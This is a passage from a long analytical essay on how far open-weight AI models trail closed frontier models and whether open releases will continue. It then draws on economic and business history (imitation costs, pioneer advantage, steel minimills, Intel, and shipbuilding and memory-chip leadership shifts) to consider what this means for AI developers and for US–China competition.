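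The leaders also earn more money to spend on chips. According to Mozilla figures reported by Business Standard, open-weight models handled about a fifth of the activity on one large platform between May and September 2025 but brought in only about 4% of the revenue. But the difference in compute could shrink if the leaders' revenue stops keeping pace with their spending. Amazon, a well-funded newcomer, built Ergo in about six months, according to Business Today, though the model was still 175 days behind the best closed models on release. In Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 (Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).

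A leader may also learn from the prompts, code and corrections that its customers send. Amazon advertises Ergo as a way to keep this "context exhaust" away from outside providers. That is evidence that customers worry about sharing the data, but not that the data improves models. A developer of open-weight models gets less of it because the developer can't see what people do with copies on their own servers.

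A company that controls both a model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory, can adjust each to the other. Mozilla found that an independent harness had beaten an AI developer's own harness by almost 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Within two months, the developer had adapted its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best independent one. Followers can do this too, but someone who only downloads their weights has to repeat the work.

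AI-assisted research could come to affect the gap more than anything else, because a leader can use its best model, before anyone else has access to it, to develop the next one. So far there is little public evidence that this has widened the gap. Followers also use AI in their research. Amazon's agents helped produce a chip circuit that is nearly 30% more energy efficient, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), and Alibaba allegedly used Claude to develop its training software. AI-assisted research gives leaders an advantage only to the extent that their private models are better than the ones followers can rent or download.

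### Forces that narrow it

Efficiency gains make every existing level of capability cheaper. Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years, a drop of about 3.7-fold a year. But the leaders benefit too, so these gains close the gap only on tasks where performance has an upper limit.

Copying is different because it helps only the followers. Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times had halved, which is the main evidence that followers are getting faster at copying, though it comes from only two comparisons. A follower can learn only from models the leader has released, so copying can bring the lag close to zero but cannot put the follower ahead.

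The effect of a slowdown by the leaders depends on what they slow down. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, partly to improve security. If all the leaders stopped improving their models, followers would eventually catch up. They wouldn't necessarily reach Fable 5.2's score any sooner, though, and might take longer without new models to copy. The score gap would shrink, but the measured lag would keep growing until a follower matched the record. If the leaders delayed only their releases and kept improving their models in private, followers would catch up only with the public models.

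None of this evidence suggests the gap will close soon. The forces widening and narrowing it seem to have roughly balanced since 2024. If that changes, it will probably change first on long agent tasks, where scores have the most room to rise and the leaders have the most private experience.

### Will followers keep publishing their weights?

All these arguments assume that someone will keep releasing strong open-weight models, but a developer's policy can change quickly, as Meta's did. After several generations of open-weight Llama models, Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. Outsiders could use it only through Meta's own products or, if Meta selected them, through a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more restricted than the models rivals were selling.

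Four months later, Meta changed course again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models for personal computers, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones (The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

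The larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. So the public had no weights for Meta's best model for about six months.

Alibaba seems to be moving in the opposite direction. In August, The Straits Times still counted its large Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models, but Alibaba sells the newer Qwen 4 only through an API.

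Moonshot still publishes its best model, K3.1 Pro, but with conditions. Large resellers need a separate agreement, and any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. Moonshot reports that the released version solves 81% of the problems in a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. An open-weight release can therefore match the frontier in general ability and still lag in a field that its developer considers dangerous.

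Amazon's licence has a similar rule for resellers with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Amazon has a clear commercial reason to publish weights, since it can earn money by hosting Ergo and developing chips to run it. It says it will release more models. Demand for American models could also grow because Amazon's customers fear that new US rules will block Chinese models or force companies to disclose that they use them.

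These companies publish weights because it currently suits their business, but that may change for a company that takes the lead. If they all stopped, the existing models would remain available, but the public's lag would grow by a day every day. Capabilities would still spread among developers, as Qwen 4 shows, but the public couldn't download the new models.

### Forecasts for 2027

The best open-weight model will probably stay three to eight months behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, averaged over every day of 2027. This forecast would be wrong if the average fell outside that range, or if an open-weight model held first place outright for a month.

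If Fogelson and colleagues are right about measures, the gap should shrink in benchmark scores but grow in time horizons measured in hours. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on both PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. By the end of 2027, the best open-weight model should be within 15 points of the best closed model on both tests, while the difference between their time horizons, in hours, should be larger than it was at the end of 2026. If the difference in hours has shrunk too, followers are catching up in a way that the theory doesn't account for. Checking this will require tasks long enough to separate the best models.

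Whether developers will keep publishing their weights is harder to predict. There is perhaps a three in four chance that at least one of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta and Amazon will start selling a new flagship model in the first half of 2027 and still not have published its weights six months later.

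## What did leading firms do when rivals could copy them?

If followers stay three to eight months behind, the leading AI developers will have to make their money from models that others soon match. Companies in other industries have long faced this problem. Economists have measured how much it cost rivals to copy them, and business historians have traced which ones survived.

### The cost and speed of copying

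In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first measurements of what it costs to imitate a new product. They collected data on 48 products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates for the other 14. The cost of imitation included research, a factory, the start of marketing and any work needed to get around a patent. They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's research to the day it began selling.

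Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about half of the products, the cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had gained know-how through long experience that wasn't described in any patent.

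Patents gave firms limited protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, because a rival can often work out cheaply what a drug contains. Many firms introduced new products because they expected to profit even after imitators arrived.

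Imitators can start before a product launches. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Suppose an innovator spends a year on research, decides to develop the product and launches it two years later. At the average ratio, a rival needs about 25 months to copy it, so it ends up 25 months behind if it starts on launch day. If the rival learns of the decision 12 to 18 months after it is made and starts at once, it ends up only 13 to 19 months behind. The example combines averages from two samples, but it suggests that an early leak can shorten the innovator's lead by up to a year.

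Delays measured from citations are longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common lag between firms at 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science. A citation appears only after the borrowing firm has finished and written up its own work, so these figures include much of the time the firm spent using the idea.

### How often pioneers stay in front

Until the 1990s, most research suggested that the first company in a market had a lasting advantage. Much of it used PIMS, a database in which each business reported whether it had been "one of the pioneers". Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half led their markets. But 52% of the businesses called themselves pioneers, and the database left out companies that had already failed.

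Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to correct both problems by using records from when each market began. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell a product in a new category, and used 450 articles and 125 books to identify pioneers in 50 categories. They had enough information to calculate results for 36 of these.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
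| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the difference between the 10% that Golder and Tellis found and the roughly 30% in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to mistakes about who came first. Such mistakes are easy to make. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* credits Royal Crown with the first diet cola, while Golder and Tellis trace the product to Kirsch's No-Cal in 1952.

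An early leader was the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. On average, early leaders entered a market 13 years after the pioneer. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average was five years. Procter & Gamble, for example, launched Pampers 11 years after Chux sold the first disposable diapers. Golder and Tellis suggest that a company might do better to let others explore a market and then enter it with large resources.

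But the comparison makes waiting look safer than it is. Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders because they had already overtaken everyone else, and a company that waits can't know whether it will be one of them. The study also doesn't measure profits. In the postwar markets, the typical pioneer led for five years, and some pioneers that later failed may have made large profits while they led.

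Pioneers failed in 67% of markets for durable goods, such as video recorders, but in only 28% of markets for goods people buy repeatedly, such as soap. Golder and Tellis think this is because the technology of durable goods changes more.

A later study followed the leading brands in 125 categories from 1921 to 2010. Half of them lost their lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. ARF's *Key elements of long term market leadership* reports that brands that lost their lead almost never regained it, so it advises managers to fight hard to keep their brand's lead.

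### Who profits when copying is easy

In 1986 the economist Teece set out to explain why "a fast second or even a slow third might outperform the innovator", as quoted in *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*. He argued that the outcome depends on how hard the innovator's knowledge is to copy and on who owns the complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell an innovation, such as factories, distribution and repair services.

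If patents or secrecy protect the knowledge, the innovator has time to build these assets or find partners that have them. If copying is easy, most of the profit can go to whoever already owns them. Ownership matters most for assets that suit only a particular product. A running-shoe company can hire almost any shoe factory, but when Mazda introduced cars with rotary engines, it needed repair shops that knew how to fix those engines. Teece therefore advises innovators with weak protection to own the specialised assets and contract for the rest.

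These assets become more important as a market matures. At first, companies compete with very different designs and make few units of each. Once buyers settle on one design, competition shifts to price, and large factories and good distribution start to determine who wins. The innovator may then lose, even if the winning design is based on its ideas.

Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company that sold records and electronics, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and regular servicing. EMI had little experience providing either and was slow to see how much they mattered.

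Competitors could take EMI's scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. General Electric began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976. A year later, the US government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in October 1979. That year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to Thorn Electrical Industries. General Electric later bought what remained of the scanner business.

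Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner such as Siemens. The new rule on hospital spending probably worsened EMI's position, but it applied to all sellers, so it doesn't explain why General Electric won.

Teece uses the IBM PC as the opposite case. It launched in 1981 with mostly standard parts and wasn't especially advanced. But IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and it published enough technical information for other companies to make compatible products. By mid-1983, customers could choose from at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the PC. The same openness let rivals build compatible computers, and IBM lost its dominance. Those rivals still needed a processor that could run the PC's software, which later mattered a great deal to Intel.

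### Steelmakers retreat from the minimills

A company that can't keep rivals out of a market may retreat to a more profitable one. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made the American steel industry the best-known example of this in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He returned to it with Michael Raynor in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003).

Integrated steel mills make steel from iron ore in blast furnaces and have to be enormous to be efficient. Minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces and can compete at less than a tenth of that size. In the mid-1990s, a competitive minimill cost about $400 million to build and an integrated mill about $6 billion.

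When minimills became commercially viable in the mid-1960s, their steel was poor, and customers accepted it only for rebar, the rods that strengthen concrete. Rebar was the least profitable steel product, so the integrated mills were fairly content to give it up. Christensen and Raynor describe the retreat in stages.

| Product | Share of industry tonnage | Integrated mills' gross margin | Last integrated mill left |
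|---|---|---|---|
| Rebar | 4% | 7% | 1979 |
| Bars, rods and angle iron | 8% | 12% | 1984 |
| Structural beams | 22% | 18% | mid-1990s |
| Sheet steel | 55% | 25–30% | still competing |

Minimills could make rebar for about 20% less than integrated mills could. If rebar sold for $100 and cost an integrated mill $93 to make, a minimill could make it for about $74 and earn $26. That margin lasted only while integrated mills kept the price up. After the last of them left, the minimills competed only with each other, and the price fell by about 20%. At $80, a minimill's margin was 7%, the same as the integrated mills had earned before. To make more money, it had to learn to produce the next product in the table.

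The retreat would also have looked sensible to an integrated mill's manager who looked mainly at margins, because the average margin would have risen with each product dropped. If every ton had sold for the same price, dropping the three less profitable products would have raised that margin from about 23% to 27.5%, but the mill would have lost 38% of its tonnage and a quarter of its gross profit.

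The integrated companies tried to become more efficient. USX, the parent company of US Steel, cut the labour needed per ton of steel from over nine hours in 1980 to under three in 1991. But in 1989, the minimill company Nucor opened a plant that could cast thin slabs and roll them cheaply into sheet. USX and Bethlehem Steel had considered the same technique and rejected it, partly because the steel's surface wasn't good enough for their best customers. Nucor began with less demanding buyers, as minimills had done with rebar. Bethlehem went bankrupt in 2001. US Steel survived, and in 2021 completed its purchase of Big River Steel, a minimill company.

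### Intel leaves memory chips

Intel began in 1968 as a maker of memory chips. In 1974, it had more than 80% of the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Ten years later it had less than 4%, because Japanese companies made more reliable chips at lower cost. *Fading Memories* (1994), by Robert Burgelman of Stanford, examines how Intel left the business.

Intel introduced its first microprocessor in 1971, for a Japanese calculator company. Senior managers continued to think of Intel as a memory company, but production planners followed a rule that gave factory space first to the products with the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips. As memory prices fell, the planners gradually shifted capacity to microprocessors without waiting for senior managers to decide.

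In 1985, Andrew Grove, Intel's president, asked Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said he would get Intel out of memory chips. Although only one of Intel's eight factories still made them by then, the exit was painful. Intel cut thousands of jobs and lost more than $170 million in 1986, but by 1992 it was the world's largest chipmaker.

This success was not obvious beforehand. Soon after Intel's exit, Teece wrote that he thought the company had lost its technical lead in microprocessors as well, and that manufacturing would now decide who won. He cited Moore's view that Intel had to come close to Japanese firms in manufacturing to compete.

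### Why one retreat failed and the other worked

Teece's theory helps explain why Intel did better than his own comment suggested. Programs written for the IBM PC ran only on processors that could execute Intel's instructions. Intel had licensed other manufacturers to make its processors because customers wanted a second supplier, but it largely stopped with the 386 in 1985, and it fought AMD, a former licensee, in court for years. Better factories alone therefore didn't allow a rival to make a cheaper copy.

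The steelmakers had no similar protection. A builder could replace an integrated mill's beam with a minimill's beam of the same strength and change nothing else. When the integrated mills moved to a more profitable product, they were safe only until the minimills improved their quality enough to make it too. Sheet steel was the last large market, so the integrated mills had no other to move to once Nucor learned to make it.

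A firm's factories also affected how easily it could give up a product. Intel could use much of its memory equipment and experience to make microprocessors. A blast furnace needs a large, steady volume of production, so an integrated steel mill that gave up products had to spread the cost of its furnaces over fewer tons.

Intel also had some luck. IBM had chosen an Intel processor for the PC in 1981, four years before Intel decided to leave memory, and nobody then knew how much software people would write for it. The American company Micron survived without leaving memory chips and is still a major producer.

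Intel later chose not to give up the cheap end of its market. In the 1990s, Christensen told Grove the story of the steel mills, and Grove saw a parallel with the cheap processors that rivals were selling for low-cost computers. Intel launched its own cheap processor, the Celeron, in 1998.

### Does Christensen's theory hold up?

Christensen generalised from steel and other cases to a theory of disruptive innovation. According to the theory, established companies improve their products beyond what many customers need. A newcomer then offers something worse but cheaper or more convenient, and gradually improves it. The established companies could respond but don't, because their best customers and highest profits are elsewhere.

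Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this account in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 cases from Christensen's two books and consulted 79 industry experts. For each case, they asked whether the established companies had been improving their products, whether the products had exceeded customers' needs, whether the companies had been able to respond, and whether disruption had ruined them. Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions.

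King and Baatartogtokh found that many companies had failed for other reasons, such as costs left over from the past or changes in the most efficient size of a business. Such costs mattered in steel. When Bethlehem collapsed, a federal agency had to take over pensions for about 95,000 workers and retirees, a burden that younger minimill companies didn't have. Bethlehem would have owed much of this money even if it had built minimills in the 1970s. King and Baatartogtokh conclude that stories of disruption are useful as warnings but can't replace analyzing the particular case.

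Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald answered critics more generally in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), arguing that people often call any successful newcomer disruptive, and that disruption is a long process that doesn't always succeed. In a 2018 review, Christensen and colleagues wrote that the theory had changed as researchers found cases that didn't fit, and that how established companies respond needed more study.

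The survey's cases came from Christensen's own books, so misuse of the term by others can't explain its result. But requiring all four conditions is a strict test, and applying it depends on experts' judgements about events that were often decades old. The survey is good evidence that the full pattern is rare. It is weaker evidence about the narrower lesson from steel, that a company can raise its margins by giving up products while a rival prepares to follow it into the next market.

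### What carries over to AI developers

The leading AI developers resemble the integrated mills in some ways. Followers sell cheaper models for tasks that don't need the best one, while the leaders earn most from demanding customers. Knowledge also leaks early, through staff, suppliers and the models' output.

Copying seems to be cheaper in AI than in the industries Mansfield studied. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly 9% of GPT-5's estimated compute, while Mansfield's imitators spent an average of 65% of what the innovators spent. But his figure includes the cost of factories and marketing, and the compute figure leaves out research and failed experiments.

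Followers may also catch up much faster in AI. Minimills took about 25 years to get from rebar to sheet steel, and Intel had more than a decade to move from memory to microprocessors. An AI leader that retreats to a harder task may have only months before a follower can do it too. A leader that doesn't already own complementary assets would then have much less time to build them.

EMI's competitors had to build scanners, and each new minimill cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company with suitable servers can start selling an open-weight model almost at once. Servers and access to customers remain scarce, so under Teece's theory more of the profit should go to the companies that have them. This could favour Amazon or Google even when another developer made the model.

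AI models also lack the protection that Intel had. They accept ordinary text, so many customers can switch between them far more easily than a PC owner in 1986 could switch to an incompatible processor. Switching becomes harder if a customer builds its work around one company's agents, which gives the leaders one reason to sell agents.

Leading AI developers can use their existing servers and methods to make cheaper models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Sol, whereas integrated steelmakers had to build a new kind of plant to compete with minimills. An AI leader can therefore move to more demanding products without leaving the cheaper ones to its followers, as long as it has enough computing power for both.

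## Why has industrial leadership passed from one country to another?

The Japanese companies that pushed Intel out of memory chips in the 1980s lost first place about ten years later to South Korea's Samsung. In shipbuilding, the lead has passed from Britain to Japan, then to South Korea, and then to China in the past hundred years. Economists and political scientists have several theories about why a country loses its lead, and these support different expectations for the United States and China in AI.

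### How shipbuilding and memory chips changed hands

The table gives approximate shares of the tonnage that shipyards completed and of sales of DRAM memory chips.

| Industry | Change of leader | Date | Market shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Britain to Japan | 1956 | Britain 60% in 1913 and under 4% in 1975, when Japan had 50% |
| Ships | Japan to South Korea | around 2000 | Just under 40% each in 2000 |
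| Ships | South Korea to China | 2010 | China 38% and South Korea 33% in 2010; China over 50% in 2024 |
| Memory chips | United States to Japan | 1982 | US 70% in the late 1970s and 20% in 1986, when Japan had over 75% |
| Memory chips | Japan to South Korea | 1993 | South Korea 70% in early 2025 |

British shipyards traditionally riveted steel plates together one by one on the slipway. Japanese yards welded large sections of hull in workshops and then joined them together, which let many teams work at once. *Changes in Industrial Leadership and Catch-Up by Latecomers in Shipbuilding Industry* (Lim, Kim and Lee) attributes Japan's rise to adopting this method quickly, while British yards delayed because their unions opposed it. American yards had already used the method to build cargo ships during the Second World War, and an American shipowner who leased a former naval yard at Kure in 1951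 helped bring it to Japan.

When Hyundai started building ships in the early 1970s, it had to import its technology from countries such as Britain and Japan. Orders collapsed after the 1973 oil crisis. The Japanese government had the country's shipyards scrap about a third of their capacity, while South Korean companies kept opening new docks, and by 1983 South Korea had the second-largest capacity in the world. Its yards later specialised in ships that are hard to build, such as liquefied gas carriers. China had lower wages than South Korea, and from 2006 its government supported shipyards with subsidies and cheap credit.

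A new generation of memory chips appeared every three or four years, so newcomers had to develop the current generation and the next one at the same time. Japanese companies moved ahead with 16- and 64-kilobit chips, and Samsung with 4- and 16-megabit chips. Both times, the leaders became cautious about investing when the market fell, while the newcomers kept spending. This history comes mainly from *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017).

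Japan's government coordinated a research project that helped its chipmakers catch up. South Korea's government, by contrast, doubted the country could succeed in semiconductors and did little to help Samsung enter the market. Samsung got more help from a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan, which set a minimum price for DRAM in the American market. The agreement brought Japanese producers a windfall but also protected Samsung from a price war. The 1993 date in the table refers to Samsung's rise to first place, though Japanese companies together still sold more DRAM for several years.

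Shin (2015) observed that the lead in memory chips had not changed hands again for more than two decades. Lee and Malerba, drawing on Shin's research, give three reasons: South Korean companies kept expanding their own abilities; memory chips split into more technical standards and became less of a commodity; and making DRAM and flash memory together saved money. A newcomer therefore had to match a whole range of products.

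### The product cycle

The economist Raymond Vernon set out an early explanation of why industries move abroad in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle* (1966). Companies first make a new product in a rich country, because that is where people can afford it. The design still changes often, so engineers need to be close to customers and suppliers. Once the design settles, production costs matter more. A company continues to export from home as long as

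marginal cost at home + transport cost < average cost of production abroad

The left side includes only the cost of making and shipping extra units, because the home factory already exists, while the right side includes the cost of a new factory. If an extra unit costs $60 to make and $10 to ship, a foreign factory would be worth building at an average cost of $65 but not at $75. Production moves first to other rich countries and eventually, when the product is fully standardised, to poorer ones.

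Vernon's theory only partly fits the chip industry. American companies began to assemble chips in Asia in the 1960s, as the theory would predict, but the Japanese companies that overtook them were independent competitors that developed their own chips, and the technology was still changing quickly. Shipbuilding fits a little better, since each new leader had lower wages than the last, though Japan also had a better production method. Lee and Malerba object that the theory explains only how latecomers enter an industry and implicitly assumes that leadership stays in the advanced countries.

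In *The Product Cycle Hypothesis in a New International Environment* (1979), Vernon argued that his theory explained less than it once had, because many innovating companies now had subsidiaries abroad and national markets had changed. A company with factories in several countries doesn't have to introduce a product at home first.

### How experience can hold a leader back

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) suggests that a country can lose its lead because it is too good at the old technology. In 1700, the Netherlands produced about 50% more per person than Britain. The Dutch were strong in shipping, banking and trade, so they had little reason to try cotton spinning. The British, who were poorer, tried it and were ahead of the Dutch by 1820.

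Their model has two countries with equally large workforces. They can produce food equally well, and food production never improves. Manufacturing improves with experience, but each technology improves more slowly as it matures. Companies share what they learn with others in their own country but not with those abroad. Consumers spend more than half their income, a share μ, on manufactured goods.

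At first, the leader makes all the manufactured goods and the follower makes all the food. Since the workforces are equal, the leader's wage is μ / (1 − μ) times the follower's. Then a new technology appears, with which neither country has any experience. Let A₁ be the leader's current output per worker with the old technology and A₂(0) the output per worker that either country would get from the new technology at the start. The leader keeps the old technology and the follower adopts the new one if

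(1 − μ) / μ < A₂(0) / A₁ < 1

The right-hand part means the new technology is at first less productive than the leader's old one. The left-hand part means it is productive enough for the follower's lower wages to make up the difference.

Suppose consumers spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods, so the leader's wage is 1.5 times the follower's, say $15 an hour and $10. The leader makes 10 units an hour with the old technology, at a cost of $1.50 each. A beginner with the new technology makes only 8. Switching would raise the leader's cost to about $1.88, so its companies keep the old technology, but the follower can use the new one to make the goods for $1.25. If the new technology started at 6 units an hour, the follower's cost would be $1.67 and no one would adopt it.

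The follower then gains experience. The next table shows what happens if the leader's output stays at 10 units an hour.

| Follower's output per hour with the new technology | Leader's wage relative to the follower's | Share of the follower's workers in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet available | 1.50 | 0% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 10% |
| 9 | 1.11 | 16% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 100% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 100% |

In this model, leadership passes to the follower only if the new technology is at first less productive for the experienced leader than the old one. If a beginner could make 11 units an hour with the new technology, the leader's companies would adopt it immediately. They would probably stay ahead, because their larger industry would gain experience faster.

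A company in the leading country might foresee all this and still not switch, because it would bear the early losses itself while its competitors at home shared the benefits of what it learned. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could make the country better off by encouraging companies to switch early.

They add that the wage difference must be large, experience with the old technology must not help much with the new one, and the new technology must eventually be much better. Welded ships meet these conditions fairly well. British yards had skilled riveters and higher wages than Japanese ones, and some early welded ships had cracked, so British managers had reason to doubt welding. The model doesn't include the unions' resistance, which Lim and colleagues consider the reason for the delay.

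Memory chips fit the model poorly. Each generation built on the last, so experience remained useful, and the leaders knew that the next chip would be better. Leadership still passed to another country twice, which shows that it can change without the mechanism Brezis and colleagues describe. Cameras support the model's point about experience. When digital technology replaced film, Japanese companies could reuse much of what they knew about single-lens reflex cameras, and according to Lee and Malerba they stayed in the lead.

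### Windows of opportunity

Lee and Malerba divide a country's rise and fall in an industry into four stages: entry, gradual catch-up, forging ahead and falling behind. Low wages can help a country enter, but catching up takes years of learning. To forge ahead, it also needs a window of opportunity, such as a new technology or a change in demand or government policy. Its companies, universities, banks and government then have to respond to that opportunity better than those of the leading country.

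In mobile phones, America's Motorola kept investing heavily in analogue technology after digital networks had started to spread, and Finland's Nokia overtook it in 1998. Nokia later kept its old operating system too long, and Samsung overtook it in 2012 with phones that used Google's Android. Changes in demand can also give followers a chance to catch up, either because a new group of customers appears or because a slump makes it cheap to enter an industry. During a slump in steel, South Korea's POSCO bought modern equipment cheaply from established companies. Rules can matter too, as they did in regional jets. Agreements with American pilots' unions kept airlines' regional partners from flying planes with more than 50 seats, which suited Canada's Bombardier. When the agreements became less strict, demand shifted to the larger planes of Brazil's Embraer.

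This theory covers both ships and memory chips partly because it is so flexible. Technology, demand or policy changes in almost every decade, so a researcher who already knows that leadership changed can usually find a window of opportunity that explains it. A better test would identify the windows in advance and count how often the leader stayed ahead. Lee and Malerba compare six industries with eleven changes of leadership but only two long periods without one, and two periods are too few to tell what keeps a leader in place.

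Lee and Malerba also acknowledge that it is hard to say whether a leader that ignored a new technology made a mistake. New technologies are often more expensive and less reliable at first, so staying with the old one may have been reasonable at the time. They agree with Brezis and colleagues on this point.

### Jeffrey Ding on invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain the rise of whole economies rather than single industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country benefits more from using a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, in many parts of its economy than from inventing it first or dominating the industry that makes it. He calls this adoption by users "diffusion". Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the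 Rise of Great Powers*, which includes a reply from Ding.

Ding's first case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution, where machines spread through many industries because the country had enough engineers to install and improve them. Many of these engineers learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. In the late 19th century, Germany had outstanding chemists, but the United States became more productive because its factories widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy. In each case, the successful country trained a broad base of engineers as well as a few leading experts.

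Japan's experience shows that a country can lead in memory chips without becoming the leading economy. Brezis and colleagues wrote in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but it didn't, and American productivity grew rapidly in the later 1990s.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, doubts that Japan could have overtaken the United States in any case, because its population was so much smaller. Ding answers that Japan was a real challenger, since in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. But Japan had about half as many people, so it would have needed roughly twice America's output per person to have the larger economy. The case is therefore better evidence about productivity than about which country becomes the stronger power.

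Daniel Drezner objects that people recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits take decades to appear, far longer than most politicians plan ahead. Ding points to a method that counts how many fields have patents mentioning a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which training institutions work, so he risks inferring that a country's institutions were good because adoption succeeded. Ding concedes that the institutions took a different form in each period but says they served the same purpose. His reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because others still couldn't use the theory to identify the right institutions before the results are known.

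### What the theories predict for the United States and China

The product cycle theory predicts that American companies will keep introducing new capabilities while cheaper producers abroad take over the standard ones. This roughly describes the market in late 2026, in which Chinese developers sell cheaper models for routine work and trail the leaders by months. But Vernon's reason for moving production abroad applies only weakly to AI, because sending a model's output to another country costs almost nothing and a company needs chips and electricity more than cheap labour.

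Under the leapfrogging model, the United States would keep its lead unless a new method appears that looks worse to American developers at first. The leaders readily adopted the last big change in method, reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced and the others soon built too. A more likely candidate is a way of training on Chinese-made chips or with far less compute. Companies with plenty of Nvidia processors have little reason to use a method that starts out worse, but export controls may leave Chinese companies no choice. For China to take the lead with such a method, it would eventually have to beat the American approach at full scale. So far, the best evidence shows only that it can help a follower reach an existing level of capability more cheaply.

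Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that the follower has lower costs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, and in the model a twofold wage gap would let the follower adopt a technology that is at first only slightly more than half as productive. But chips are also a large part of the cost of AI, and Chinese companies have more trouble getting them. The second is that knowledge stays within a country and companies there share it. AI methods cross borders through papers and distillation, and leading companies keep some of what they learn secret. A leader that can keep the benefits to itself has more reason to invest in a method that isn't yet competitive.

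Lee and Malerba's theory suggests looking for changes that favour China. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers have a large home market with less foreign competition. American export controls make it harder for them to train models, but also create demand for Chinese chips. The history of memory chips suggests that if investors lost interest in AI and American companies cut their spending, Chinese companies with government support or profits from other businesses could keep building and catch up. The leaders' enormous spending on chips currently works against this.

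Ding expects the United States to do better because he thinks it is more capable of training people to use AI throughout the economy. He sees China as weaker in software engineering and in companies' use of digital technology. In 2023 he argued that China was much worse at adopting technology than most accounts suggested, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* raises the possibility that open-source AI and strong technology companies are closing this gap. But open-weight models are free to download in both countries, so a Chinese model can also speed up adoption in America.

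To test Ding's prediction, researchers would need to compare how much AI raises productivity across each economy. The share of companies that use AI is a poor substitute, because a company that has bought a few subscriptions counts the same as one that has reorganised its work. A broad base of engineers might also become less important to adoption. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could replace workers so quickly that it drives its own adoption.

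Some of the theories are compatible, since China could take the lead in models while the United States gained more from using them. They disagree most clearly about why an industry's leader loses its place. The leapfrogging model would fit well if a Chinese developer took the lead with a method that American companies had dismissed as inferior. The history of memory chips would be a better guide if China caught up during a slump by spending more on familiar methods.

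Neither history is a close match for AI. Samsung and the Japanese shipyards took market share by selling large quantities of physical goods, while American and Chinese AI models are usually compared on test scores. A Chinese model could become the most widely used in the world because it is free and still score lower than Claude. Samsung also built its memory chips without the leading country restricting its supply of the most important equipment. The older changes of leadership took a decade or more, and ChatGPT came out only four years ago.

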